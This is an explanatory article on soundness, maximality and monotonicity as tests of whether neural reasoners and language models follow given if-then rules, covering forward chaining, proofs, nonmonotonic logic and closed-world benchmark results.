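# Soundness and maximality as tests of whether a neural reasoner follows its rules

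## What is a neural reasoner, and what are its rules?

A neural reasoner is a trained neural network that takes in facts and if-then rules and outputs what follows from them. Some take in only facts, because training has already fixed the rules. A reasoner is sound if it derives only what its rules support, and maximal if it applies every rule whose conditions are met. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) combines these two requirements with monotonicity, the requirement that a reasoner forget nothing it has derived, to describe the ways a language model can disobey the rules in its prompt. This matters in practice because developers steer language models with system prompts and task descriptions, and the models often fail to comply.

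Stating the requirements exactly takes a little logic, most of it decades old.

### Facts, rules and what follows from them

Xue and colleagues borrow an example from the video game Minecraft, where players craft items from other items. The player has a sheep and a log. A sheep yields wool, wool yields string, a log yields a stick, and string and a stick together yield a fishing rod. With the letters A for sheep, B for wool, C for string, D for log, E for stick and F for fishing rod, the recipes become four rules:

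A → B, B → C, D → E, C ∧ E → F

The sign ∧ means "and", and the starting facts are A and D. The if-part of a rule is called its body, and the then-part is called its head. All four rules are Horn rules, named after the logician Alfred Horn. The body of a Horn rule joins plain statements with "and", the head is one plain statement, and neither contains "or" or "not". An "or" in the body would cause no problem, since two rules with the same head can express it, as Antić (2026) points out in *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs*. But a simple list of facts cannot record the result of a rule with "or" in its head. If a log yielded a stick or a plank, the player would know that one of the two was available but not which.

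A statement "follows from" facts and rules, or is entailed by them, if it holds in every situation in which all the facts and rules hold. Suppose the player has only the sheep. Exactly four sets of statements contain A and respect all four recipes: {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, F}, {A, B, C, E, F} and {A, B, C, D, E, F}. The larger sets are allowed because no recipe rules out, for example, that the player found a fishing rod. Only A, B and C occur in all four sets, so the sheep and the recipes entail only those three statements, which are also the smallest set. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz (2018), in *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks*, define entailment this way and rely on the fact that such a smallest set always exists for rules of this kind. Once the player also has the log, only the set of all six statements remains.

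Listing every possible set soon becomes hopeless, because n statements have 2ⁿ subsets. Forward chaining gets to the answer without the list. It works on a proof state, the set of facts held at a given step, and repeats one operation:

Apply(s) = s ∪ { head of r : r is a rule whose body lies inside s }

In words, the next state is the current state plus the heads of all rules whose bodies it contains. From the sheep and the log this gives

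{A, D} → {A, B, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E, F}

The first step adds both wool and the stick, because {A, D} contains the bodies of both A → B and D → E. The second step adds string, because B → C could not apply until B was in the state. A fourth application changes nothing, and the set at which the process stops is the closure of the starting facts.

Keeping the current state prevents facts from being lost between steps. The operator that Antić uses, which is standard in logic programming, outputs only the heads, but it treats each starting fact as a rule with an empty body, so every application derives the starting facts again. Without either method, the player in the crafting example never gets a fishing rod. {A, D} gives {B, E}, which gives {C}, which gives the empty set, so the stick is gone by the time the string arrives.

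Reasoners can also differ in when they add new facts. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes a logic engine that adds each new fact immediately, so later rules in the same pass can use it. If such an engine applied the four recipes in the order above, it would get from {A, D} to all six statements in one pass. It would reach the same closure as the step-by-step operator but through a different sequence of states, so a grader who compares whole sequences would mark it wrong.

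Repetition has to stop if there are finitely many statements. A state never shrinks, so each application either adds at least one statement or leaves the state as it was, and once the state stays put it stays put for good. With six statements, two of them present from the start, at most four applications can add anything. The example needs three. (Rules that quantify over objects are less tame, and Xue and colleagues warn that applying all of them may produce infinitely many new facts.)

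The stopping point, or closure, contains exactly the statements that the facts and rules entail. *The semantics of predicate logic as a programming language* (Van Emden and Kowalski, 1976) is the classic source for this result, and the argument is short for plain statements. Let M be any set that contains the starting facts and respects every rule. The starting state lies inside M. If a state lies inside M, then M contains the body of every rule that applies to that state, and therefore the head, so the next state also lies inside M. The closure therefore lies inside every such M, so the facts and rules entail everything in it. Conversely, the closure contains the starting facts and respects every rule, because if it contained a rule's body but not its head, applying the rule again would add the head. The closure is therefore one of the sets M, so it contains every statement common to all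 of them, which is every statement the facts and rules entail.

Alglave and Cousot (2026) also show in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* that closing a closed set changes nothing and that adding facts never removes a conclusion, so a player who picks up a bucket can still make the fishing rod. The paper's rule format is deliberately broad. It covers grammars, deductive databases and the proof systems of classical and modal logic, so the crafting example is less trivial than it looks.

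### Four kinds of neural reasoner

The network closest to forward chaining predicts the next proof state. Xue and colleagues write a state as a string of zeros and ones with one place per statement, so {A, D} becomes 100100, and the rule C ∧ E → F as the pair 001010 and 000001. Given the rules and the starting state, the network outputs the string for the next state, which is added to the input for the following round. The full output is a sequence of states, so a mistake is visible at the step where it occurs.

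Other networks answer a single question. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa on short English passages of facts and rules, each followed by a statement. The network outputs one number, and a number above zero counts as "true". In one passage, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true after two rule applications. The rule about big people contains a variable, but the passage names only Alan, Bob, Charlie and Dave, so the rule is shorthand for four rules without variables, one for each person. The answer "true" doesn't show which rules the network used, or whether it used any.

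A language model can also write out its conclusions in words. In the crafting example from *Logicbreaks*, the prompt contains the recipes, the starting items, and the question of what the player can create. Some prompts also prescribe a procedure. Under one in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), the model must list the rules and facts, work backwards from the query to subgoals, discard rules that do not contribute, match the remaining rules against the facts, and repeat until the derived facts settle the query. If asked whether the player can make string, a model that followed this procedure would discard the recipes for the stick and the fishing rod, derive wool and then string, and stop. Its answer would be correct even though E and F never appeared. A reasoner that answers a single query has good reason not to derive everything, which suggests that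 the same requirement will not suit every reasoner.

Graph networks come from work on databases. A knowledge graph stores facts about named things and the relations between them. Such graphs are usually incomplete, and the completion task is to predict the missing facts. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, and Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, treat the network as a map from one set of facts to another, in three stages:

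- An encoder turns each named thing into a vertex, each relation between two things into an edge, and each property of a thing into a 1 at a fixed place in that vertex's label.
- The network recomputes every label, layer by layer, from the vertex's own numbers and those of its neighbours, and a threshold turns the final numbers back into zeros and ones.
- A decoder reads the new set of facts off the graph.

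In this scheme the Minecraft player would be one vertex with the label 100100. Edges come through unchanged, but labels do not have to: nothing in the general design guarantees that a property in the input is still there in the output. To predict new relations as well as new properties, researchers add vertices that stand for pairs of things. (The word "sound" in both titles describes a rule relative to a network. It means that the network predicts everything the rule derives, which is not the soundness of a reasoner.)

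### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

Clark and colleagues put the rules in the input and change them from one example to the next, so their network has to learn to apply whatever rules the passage contains. They contrast this with inducing rules from examples, such as working out from family histories that a parent's parent is a grandparent.

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz fix the rules and vary only the facts. One of their examples has the rule that an object is wherever its holder is, so if Mary is in the kitchen and holds the apple, the apple is in the kitchen. The network has to learn this rule during training, from sets of facts and their consequences, because it never receives the rule as input. It then has to apply the rule to facts it has not seen. A different rule set needs a separately trained network. The rules are still written down, so anyone can compute what the network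 should output.

In knowledge graph completion, often nobody has written the rules down beforehand. The network trains on facts and learns whatever regularities help it predict others. If it follows rules at all, researchers have to recover them from the trained weights, so asking whether it "follows its rules" means something weaker than it does when the rules are given in advance.

Language models receive rules in the prompt but have also learned a great deal in training, and the two can conflict. The prompt in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* gives "Sam is a cat" as an example of a fact and "Cats are birds" as an example of a rule. A model that follows the prompt has to conclude that Sam is a bird.

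### Why rule-following is easy to specify

A behavioural specification defines exactly which outputs are correct for each input, regardless of how the system works inside. Clark and colleagues likewise claim only that their network emulates the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, and they leave open whether it is "actually 'reasoning'".

The specification for Horn rules is itself a program. Forward chaining computes the right answer in time polynomial in the size of the rules and facts. A program used this way is called an oracle. For the four recipes, the complete specification of a next-state predictor fits in a table of 64 rows, one for each possible state. The answer for 100100 is 110110, and the answer for 001010 (string and a stick, nothing else) is 001011. Most tasks people give neural networks have no such specification. No program defines the correct summary of a news article,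 so evaluators rely on human judgement or comparison with examples.

An oracle needs formal rules, but many of these networks read English. Clark and colleagues therefore started with logic. They generated a small random theory with up to 16 facts and 9 rules, ran forward inference to find all its implications, and picked questions from among the implications and the unproven statements. They used templates to turn everything into English only after they had the correct answers. The engine in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* has the harder task of parsing sentences such as "All cats are animals" into rules before it can chain them and look up the query. If the parser misreads a sentence, the engine will compute the exact consequences of the wrong rules.

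An oracle's reliability depends on the rule language. In *TANSAR* (2026), a symbolic solver running without a language model matched the reference answer on all 600 questions from ProofWriter, a synthetic rule-reasoning dataset. On FOLIO, whose problems use the fuller language of first-order logic, the same project's solver could parse 199 of 204 examples and matched the reference on 187 of those (94%). The solver only approximates entailment in first-order logic, but some of the twelve mismatches may come from errors in the dataset, since the five examples it could not parse had syntax errors in their annotated formulas. A tester can therefore check answers exactly when the problems use Horn rules, but may have to work out whether the solver or the reference is wrong when they use first-order logic.

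Even with Horn rules, the specification must define the correct answer to a query that lies outside the closure. Clark and colleagues count such a query as false. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models apply the convention stated in the prompt. In one scenario, a service has passed its unit tests, and a service may deploy if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The record contains nothing about approval, so forward chaining does not derive permission to deploy. The correct answer is "unknown" if the prompt declares the record open and "false" if it declares the record complete. If the prompt declares only some kinds of fact complete, the correct answer is one or the other, depending on the query. Llama 4 Scout answered 71% of all the questions correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 18% of the scenarios where the convention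 changes the answer.

Specifications also differ in how much of the output they cover. A specification for a yes-or-no reasoner covers a single answer, so a network that answers "yes" to the fishing rod meets it whether it derived the stick or guessed. A specification for the closure covers every statement but not the steps used to derive them. Xue and colleagues set the strictest requirement of the three. They count a next-state predictor as correct only if its whole sequence of states matches the one that forward chaining generates, and they break this requirement down into monotonicity, maximality and soundness.

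## What exactly do soundness, maximality and monotonicity require?

Xue and colleagues define all three properties for a run, a sequence of proof states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on in which s₀ is the set of starting facts. They write a rule as a pair (α, β), where α is the set of statements in the body and β the set of statements in the head. The sign ⊆ means "lies inside", and ∈ means "is a member of". A run is

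- monotone if, for every step t, sₜ ⊆ sₜ₊₁. Each state keeps everything in the state before it.
- maximal if, for every step t and every rule (α, β), α ⊆ sₜ implies β ⊆ sₜ₊₁. Whenever the body of a rule holds in one state, its head is in the next.
- sound if, for every step t, p ∈ sₜ₊₁ implies that p ∈ sₜ or that p ∈ β for some rule (α, β) with α ⊆ sₜ. Every statement in the new state was there already or is the head of a rule that applied.

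The head is a set only for convenience. "A log yields a stick and a plank" is shorthand for two Horn rules with the same body. Xue and colleagues split such rules this way when they relate their problem to standard logic.

Each definition compares two neighbouring states, so anyone who has the rules can check a step without knowing how the run began or where it should end. The condition on s₀ still matters. In the crafting example, a run that starts with all six items and stays there meets all three requirements at every step. If the player actually has only a sheep and a log, the run is wrong only because its initial state is wrong.

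The first correct step of that example goes from {A, D} to {A, B, D, E}. A model with six statements has 64 candidates for the next state. Monotonicity allows the 16 that contain A and D, maximality allows the 16 that contain B and E, and soundness allows the 16 that contain nothing outside {A, B, D, E}. Any two of the requirements leave four candidates, and all three together leave only {A, B, D, E}.

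### Together they leave only one run

Xue and colleagues prove that, for any set of rules, a run is monotone, maximal and sound if and only if it matches forward chaining at every step.

One direction follows from the definition of Apply. If each state s is followed by Apply(s), the run is monotone because Apply(s) contains s, maximal because Apply(s) contains the heads of all rules that apply to s, and sound because Apply(s) contains nothing else.

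For the other direction, take any run that has all three properties, and any step t.

1. By soundness, every statement in sₜ₊₁ is in sₜ or in the head of a rule that applied. So sₜ₊₁ ⊆ Apply(sₜ), which bounds the new state from above.
2. By monotonicity, sₜ ⊆ sₜ₊₁.
3. By maximality, the heads of all rules that apply to sₜ are in sₜ₊₁.
4. Apply(sₜ) is just sₜ together with those heads, so Apply(sₜ) ⊆ sₜ₊₁, which bounds the new state from below.
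5. Two sets that lie inside each other are equal, so sₜ₊₁ = Apply(sₜ).

Since s₀ is the set of starting facts, s₁ has to be Apply(s₀), s₂ has to be Apply(s₁), and so on to the end of the run.

The theorem follows easily from the definitions, which split the equation sₜ₊₁ = Apply(sₜ) into three inclusions. It is useful for diagnosis because it guarantees that the list of possible errors is complete. A wrong state contains a statement it should not, which violates soundness, or lacks one it should contain. Any missing statement was in the previous state, so losing it violates monotonicity, or was the head of a rule that applied, so failing to derive it violates maximality. Both violations occur if a model goes from {A, B} to {A} under the rule A → B, because it drops B and fails to derive it again.

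*Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) describes a neural construction that imitates forward chaining with numbers between 0 and 1, counting a statement as held when its number exceeds one half. The proof that the construction matches forward chaining makes the same division into three cases. An error on statements already held would break monotonicity, an error on statements that some rule newly supports would break maximality, and an error on statements that no applicable rule supports would break soundness.

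### No property follows from the other two

A single rule, A → B, and a spare statement C are enough to show this.

A model that only repeats its input produces {A}, {A}, {A}. Its runs are monotone because it drops no facts and sound because it adds none, but it never applies the rule.

A model that asserts everything goes from {A} to {A, B, C} and stays there. The run is monotone because it keeps A, and maximal because it derives B, but it is not sound, because nothing supports C. If C were left out, this model would give the right answer, so a test of soundness has to include statements that do not follow.

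A model that goes from {A} to {B} has applied the only rule and asserted only its head. The step is maximal and sound, but it is not monotonic because it drops A.

The forgetful model is less contrived than it may look, because it behaves like the operator that outputs only rule heads, for which *Logic program proportions* (2018) gives the textbook formula. Unless the starting facts are also rules, that operator loses the player's sheep and log at the first step, yet every step it takes is sound and maximal. *Finite-Choice Logic Programming* (2024), which deals with a language whose rules can offer a choice of values, avoids this problem by defining an operator that combines the current database with the heads of all satisfied rules, so the result always includes what was there before.

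The requirements are independent across runs in general, but not at every state. Once a run reaches its closure, the state to which no rule can add anything, all the relevant heads are already present, so a model that keeps the state also satisfies maximality. A model that only repeats its input is therefore correct from that point on, and a test with most of its steps after the closure would make that model look much better than it is.

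### Monotone over steps and monotone over inputs

Antić notes that the operator that collects only heads is monotone, even though it has just lost a sheep and a log. The definition of monotonicity above concerns successive states of one run, while Antić uses the word to compare two inputs. If one set of facts is contained in another, the output for the smaller set is contained in the output for the larger. Logicians use this second sense when they call a logic monotonic.

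Apply is monotone over inputs, meaning that if s ⊆ s′, then Apply(s) ⊆ Apply(s′). This holds because any rule whose body lies inside s also has its body inside s′, so Apply adds to s′ every head that it adds to s. Repeating the argument shows that, at every step of forward chaining, the set reached from s′ contains the set reached from s. Apply is also monotone over rules, since adding a rule never disables an existing one.

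Neither kind of monotonicity implies the other. The operator that collects only heads is monotone over inputs but drops facts between steps. Conversely, suppose a model goes from {A} to {A, B} when the player has only a sheep, but stays at {A, D} when the player also has a log, perhaps because the extra fact interferes with its prediction. Both runs are monotone over steps because neither drops a fact, but the model is not monotone over inputs because adding the log removes wool (B) from the output.

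In that example, the run from {A, D} is not maximal. A model whose runs have all three properties reproduces forward chaining, which is monotone over inputs. So if a model loses a conclusion when it gets an extra fact, and both runs have the same number of steps, at least one of the runs breaks one of the three properties. But a model can be monotone over inputs without having all three properties. The model that repeats its input and the model that asserts everything are both examples.

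### A step can be unsound when its conclusion is right

Suppose a model goes from {A, D} straight to {A, B, D, E, F}. This step is unsound because {A, D} contains neither string nor a stick, so C ∧ E → F does not yet apply. The player can eventually make the fishing rod, but forward chaining adds F only two steps later.

Under a looser definition, a run is sound if it derives only statements that the facts and rules entail. The stricter property of Xue and colleagues implies this one, because the closure respects every rule, so a step that is sound in their sense never leads out of it. The converse fails, since the early F meets the looser definition but not the stricter one.

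The right notion depends on what the run is for. The early F does no harm if a user reads only the last state. But if each state is supposed to justify the next, F is unjustified, and a reader can't tell whether the model silently worked out the missing steps or guessed. The stricter definition treats both cases as errors. Under that definition, the logic engine for edge devices is also unsound if its single pass from {A, D} to all six items is treated as one step. The pass is monotone and maximal, but C and F have no support in {A, D}.

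The two notions also count mistakes differently. Say the player has only the sheep, and the model wrongly adds a log at the first step:

{A} → {A, B, D} → {A, B, C, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E, F}

The second and third steps are exactly what forward chaining would do from the same states. The run contains one unsound step but ends with three statements that do not follow from the sheep: the log, the stick and the fishing rod. Checking each step shows where the mistake occurred, and comparing the last state with the closure shows how many unsupported statements resulted. Reporting only that two of the three steps were sound would make this run look better than it is.

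The strict definitions can also count a model's correction of its own mistake as a violation. Suppose that after {A, B, D} the model withdraws the log and continues with {A, B, C}. The final answer is right, because {A, B, C} is the closure of {A}. But the correction violates monotonicity, because it removes D, and maximality, because D → E applied and E is missing. Counted by steps, the model that corrects itself has committed more violations than the model that continued with the invented log. This is harmless for a network that outputs only proof states, since the specification does not allow revisions. For a language model that reasons in prose and retracts claims, a literal reading of the definitions would penalise behaviour that most users want.

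If a run keeps its starting facts, sound steps never prevent it from reaching the closure, because forward chaining leads there from any state that contains those facts and lies inside the closure. A wasteful step therefore only adds time. Richer rule languages lose this guarantee. *Finite-Choice Logic Programming* gives an example in which the operator permits a step that assigns a value to q, although the step leads to a dead end. The rule that conflicts with this value applies only once another variable, p, has a definite value, so one cannot detect the conflict from the current state alone.

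### Maximality is not completeness

A run is complete if it derives every entailed statement by its end, in whatever order. Xue and colleagues remark that their operator also gives completeness, since it applies all the feasible rules simultaneously. It is tempting to shorten this to "maximal runs are complete", or equivalently, to say that a run which misses an entailed statement must have failed to apply some rule. Two more rules show that this is false:

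A → B, A ∧ B → C

Starting from {A}, forward chaining derives B and then C. The run {A}, {B}, {} never reaches C, but it is both maximal and sound. At the first step only A → B applies, and its head is in the next state. At the second step no rule applies, because A is gone, so maximality requires nothing. The run is sound because it never asserts anything without support. The remark is correct about Apply, because Apply carries the old state forward, but maximality alone doesn't guarantee that a run derives everything forward chaining does.

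The counterexample depends on how one writes the starting facts. Antić writes them as rules with empty bodies, so the run starts from the empty set and the rules are ∅ → A, A → B and A ∧ B → C. A maximal run must then contain A from s₁ onwards, B from s₂ onwards and C from s₃ onwards, because dropping A would mean failing to apply ∅ → A. Under this convention, maximality does give completeness after enough steps, and monotonicity over steps follows from maximality and soundness, since whatever once supported a statement continues to support it. For Xue and colleagues, A is only a member of s₀, so only monotonicity keeps it in later states.

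With their convention, a monotone and maximal run is complete if it has enough steps. At every step, its state contains everything forward chaining has derived by then. Both start from the same facts. If sₜ contains the state that forward chaining reaches after t steps, then Apply(sₜ) contains the next one, because Apply is monotone over inputs. Since the run is monotone and maximal, sₜ₊₁ contains Apply(sₜ). This argument doesn't use soundness, so the model that asserts everything is also complete.

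The three properties don't ensure that a run has enough steps. The run {A, D}, {A, B, D, E} has all three but contains neither string nor a fishing rod, because it stops after one step. A run consisting of s₀ alone also has them, because it has no steps that could violate them. *Differentiable Horn Programs* relies on the classical result that forward chaining on M statements needs at most M steps. If each of M statements yields the next and the player starts with the first, the last one arrives after M − 1 steps, one short of that limit.

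Completeness without maximality is easier to come by. In the crafting example, exactly five runs from {A, D} are monotone and sound, add something at every step and end at the closure. They add the missing items in these orders:

- B, then C, then E, then F
- B, then E, then C, then F
- E, then B, then C, then F
- B, then C and E together, then F
- B and E together, then C, then F

All five runs are complete, but only the one that starts by adding B and E together is maximal. The run that adds C and E together is just as fast, at three steps, but it is not maximal because the recipe for the stick applied from the beginning and E is missing from s₁. A model that applies one rule at a time will therefore fail on maximality even though its final state is correct. To be complete, a sound and monotone run only has to add something new whenever some rule still can. It cannot grow forever, so it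 reaches the closure.

Maximality thus combines a requirement about correctness with one about timing, since the model must apply every feasible rule and do so without delay. The timing requirement makes the correct run unique. Xue and colleagues give a practical reason for this requirement, which is that nobody has to decide on an order if the model applies all feasible rules at once.

A further benefit is knowing when to stop. If a monotone and maximal run repeats a state, that state already contains the head of every rule that applies to it, so there are no conclusions left to add. If a model works through the rules in its own order, a repeated state could mean that it has finished or that it has missed something. The model that only repeats its input produces a repeated state immediately.

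### How the classical notions differ

The terms "sound" and "complete" come from logic. *The Hamiltonian Syllogistic* (Pratt-Hartmann, 2010) states the standard definitions for systems of syllogisms, such as the inference from "some p is a q" and "every q is an o" to "some p is an o". Θ ⊢ θ means that the system's inference rules can derive the sentence θ from the premises Θ, and Θ ⊨ θ means that Θ entails θ. The system is sound if Θ ⊢ θ always implies Θ ⊨ θ, and complete if Θ ⊨ θ always implies Θ ⊢ θ.

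In this sense, as Pratt-Hartmann observes, a system is sound exactly when each of its inference rules is valid, meaning that the rule's premises entail its conclusion. A crafting recipe would fail that test, because "I have a sheep" does not logically entail "I have wool". Xue and colleagues take the recipes as given and judge the model's steps against them. The two views agree once the recipes count as premises alongside the facts, because the only inference rule left is the step from a recipe and its body to its head, which is valid. On this reading, forward chaining is sound and complete in the classical sense, because its closure contains exactly the entailed statements.

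Neither usage requires the premises to be true, unlike the textbook term "sound argument", which means a valid argument with true premises. A model that follows its prompt and concludes that Sam the cat is a bird has taken a sound step, but it has not made a sound argument in the textbook sense.

Classical definitions also don't specify when a derivation takes place, so maximality has no classical counterpart. Suppose that some p is a q, every q is an o, and no o is an r. One syllogism gives "some p is an o", and another gives "some p is not an r". The relation ⊢ holds between the three premises and that last sentence because such a derivation exists, whether or not anyone writes it down. A complete reasoner, unlike a complete proof system, has to produce the conclusions. The closest classical equivalent of monotonicity over steps is the first clause in Pratt-Hartmann's definition of ⊢, which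 makes every premise derivable from any set that contains it, so a premise remains available after it is used.

A weaker version of completeness, called refutation-completeness, is relevant to reasoners that answer one query at a time. A system is refutation-complete if it derives a contradiction from every set of sentences that cannot all be true. To find out whether the player can make a fishing rod, one can assume that the player cannot and write this as the rule F → ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Forward chaining adds F at the third step and ⊥ at the fourth, so the assumption fails and the answer is yes. Xue and colleagues use this kind of translation to show that checking whether Horn rules entail a statement is equivalent to checking whether a set of such rules can all be true.

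With other forms of sentence, a set of rules can be refutation-complete without being complete. The Hamiltonian syllogistic adds sentences such as "every p is identical to every q" to the traditional ones. Pratt-Hartmann proves that no finite set of syllogistic rules is sound and complete for it, although a finite set can be sound and refutation-complete. A reasoner restricted to direct derivations by finitely many such rules would therefore miss some entailed sentences even if it applied the rules perfectly. With Horn rules, however, forward chaining derives everything they entail, so a neural reasoner that has enough steps and still misses an entailed fact has made an error.

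## For which rules and tasks are these the right requirements?

With Horn rules, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion, the closure of finitely many plain statements is finite, and plain facts and rules can't contradict each other. Rules that people write for each other often lack at least one of these features, and one of the requirements then becomes wrong or empty without a further convention.

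### Rules with exceptions

Most birds fly, but penguins do not. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor use this example in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* to show how everyday inference differs from mathematics. Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion but still believe that Tweety is a bird and that most birds fly. Monotonicity over inputs rules out this withdrawal, so it is the wrong requirement here. Logics that allow such withdrawals are called nonmonotonic.

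Adding "not" to the rules is an obvious way to express exceptions, but it causes trouble for the step-by-step definitions. Suppose "not penguin" means that the current state does not contain "penguin", and take these two rules:

Adélie → penguin, bird ∧ not penguin → flies

The starting facts are that Tweety is a bird and an Adélie, which is a species of penguin. The starting state does not contain "penguin", so both rules apply, and the next state is {bird, Adélie, penguin, flies}. Monotonicity over steps then keeps "flies" in every later state. The run meets all three requirements but wrongly concludes that Tweety flies, because the second rule relied on the absence of "penguin" before the first rule had added it.

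The usual solution is to apply the rules in layers. The reasoner applies the rules about penguins until they add nothing new, then checks whether "penguin" is absent. This works if no statement depends on its own absence. The rules "not p → q" and "not q → p" cannot be layered, because each depends on the other's result. Both {p} and {q} are stable outcomes. Under some semantics, the reasoner may conclude only what holds in every stable outcome, so it concludes neither p nor q, while under others it may settle on either outcome. A tester therefore has to choose a semantics before marking any answer wrong.

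Kraus and colleagues list negation as failure, circumscription, default logic and autoepistemic logic among the best-known nonmonotonic systems. They complain that researchers had almost always described the field by the property it lacks, monotonicity, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. They look for properties that such systems should have instead. One is cautious monotonicity, which requires that a reasoner lose none of its other conclusions when it adds one of them to its premises. Suppose that Tweety is a bird, and that birds normally fly and normally have feathers. Learning that Tweety has feathers should then leave the conclusion "Tweety flies" in place. The requirement doesn't cover learning that Tweety is a penguin, because nobody would have concluded that from "bird". A tester could check this property on a neural reasoner by feeding one of its conclusions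 back as a fact and seeing whether it still draws the others.

Kraus and colleagues also define "follows" exactly for such rules. They order possible situations by how normal they are, and β follows from α if β holds in all the most normal situations in which α holds. Tweety flies in the most normal situations where Tweety is a bird, but not in the most normal situations where Tweety is a penguin. Soundness and completeness make sense again under this definition. A reasoner is sound if it derives only what normally follows, and complete if it derives all of it. But what follows depends on the ordering, and Kraus and colleagues argue that most of the earlier systems cannot express every pattern of inference that such orderings allow. Two testers who use different systems can therefore grade the same answer differently without either making a mistake.

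### When a fact is missing

The rule about penguins makes the closed-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as false. The open-world assumption treats a missing fact as unknown. The local closed-world assumption treats a missing fact as false only if someone has declared its predicate (a property or relation such as "has deployment approval") complete.

ClosureBench, the benchmark with the service that has passed its unit tests but has no recorded approval, isolates this choice. Belardinelli and colleagues generated 320 scenarios from templates in eight domains, including hospital access, library services and robotics, and put each scenario under all three conventions, which makes 960 questions. The facts, rules and query stay the same within a scenario. A program finds the correct answer in a fixed order:

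1. If forward chaining derives the query, the answer is "true".
2. Otherwise, if the record explicitly denies the query, the answer is "false".
3. Otherwise, the convention in the prompt decides between "false" and "unknown".

In 128 control scenarios, the first or second step settles the answer, so the convention makes no difference. It does make a difference in the other 192, the core scenarios. "Core switch" accuracy is the share of core scenarios for which a model answers all three versions correctly. In the deployment scenario, the local version lists "may deploy" as complete, so the correct answer is "false". A model that answers "unknown" there gets no credit for the scenario, even if it answers the other two versions correctly.

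Belardinelli and colleagues tested six model configurations three times each at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The table gives mean percentages. Its last two columns cover only the core questions under the local convention, split by whether the prompt lists the queried predicate as complete.

| Model | All questions | Core switch | Local, predicate complete | Local, predicate open |
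|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 100.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 100.00 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 31.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 52.43 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A program that ignores the convention and treats every missing fact as unknown gets 70% of all questions right. It answers the 384 control questions correctly, along with the 192 core questions in the open world and the 96 local ones where the predicate is open. Llama 4 Scout does barely better than that. (Belardinelli and colleagues also report a simple baseline with 90% overall and 0% core switch, but these figures cannot both be right. A core switch score of zero means at least one error in each of 192 scenarios,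 so overall accuracy could not exceed 80%.)

If "false" counts as a conclusion, answering "false" when the convention calls for "unknown" is unsound, and answering "unknown" when it calls for "false" is incomplete. Mistral Medium makes about 42 errors per run, and about 41 of them are failures to conclude "false" under the local convention when the predicate is complete. Both DeepSeek models also handle open predicates perfectly but often fail on complete ones.

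Such caution can do harm when the answer leads to an action. In a variant of the benchmark, models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where the convention already justified a denial, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%. The direction of the errors also depends on the task. When Belardinelli and colleagues split the record between a complete source and a partial one, DeepSeek V4 Flash made the opposite mistake more often, treating a gap in the partial source as proof of falsity in 30% of the relevant cases.

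Another variant has 100 three-turn dialogues, and its correct answers are themselves nonmonotonic. In the first turn every predicate is open, so the answer is "unknown". In the second every predicate is complete, so the answer becomes "false". In the third only some predicates remain complete, and the answer should stay "false" if the queried predicate is one of them and return to "unknown" otherwise. Almost every model handled the change to "false" perfectly. But where the answer should have stayed "false", Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of the dialogues, Mistral Small in 79%, Mistral Medium in 33%, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 18%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4% and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

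Maverick's near-perfect scores make it unlikely that unclear questions explain the other models' errors. The evidence is still narrow, because it covers six configurations from three developers, answering template questions without paraphrases, in prompts that spelled out the convention. Some scores also change with temperature. At temperature 1, DeepSeek V4 Pro's core switch accuracy fell from 77% to 61%, while its overall accuracy fell by only three points. Many everyday prompts state no convention, so a tester has no basis for calling either "unknown" or "false" an error.

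Explicit denials also need a convention. Suppose the record lists a service as having passed its tests but not being allowed to deploy. In classical logic, it follows that the service has no approval, because the rule would let it deploy if it had approval. The program behind ClosureBench applies rules only forwards, so under the open-world convention it would label the approval "unknown". The label is fair because the prompt describes this procedure, but a model that answered "false" would lose the point for a classically valid inference.

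### Rules that never finish

Take the fact that 0 is a number and the rule that every number has a successor that is also a number:

N(0), N(x) → N(s(x))

Here s is a function symbol, which builds a new name out of an old one, so s(0) is 1 and s(s(0)) is 2. Forward chaining adds one fact per step and never stops. Each step can be monotone, maximal and sound, but no finite state contains the whole closure, so no run is complete by its end. If a rule has a variable in its head that does not occur in its body, such as "if the game has started, then x equals x", even a single step may have to add infinitely many facts. This is why Xue and colleagues warn about rules with quantifiers.

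One repair is to forbid function symbols, as the rule language Datalog does. Forward chaining can then only recombine existing names. With 10 names and a single relation between two things, there are at most 100 possible facts, so the process has to stop. The rule about big people in the passage from Clark and colleagues also only recombines existing names, so it can't make the process run forever.

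Another repair keeps the functions but weakens completeness, requiring only that every entailed fact appear after some finite number of steps. N(s(s(s(0)))) then appears at the third step. This is enough to confirm any fact that follows from the rules, but not always to rule out one that doesn't. A fact that has not appeared after a million steps may still appear later, and for Horn rules with function symbols, no general procedure can always determine whether it will. An oracle for such rules therefore cannot label every negative example.

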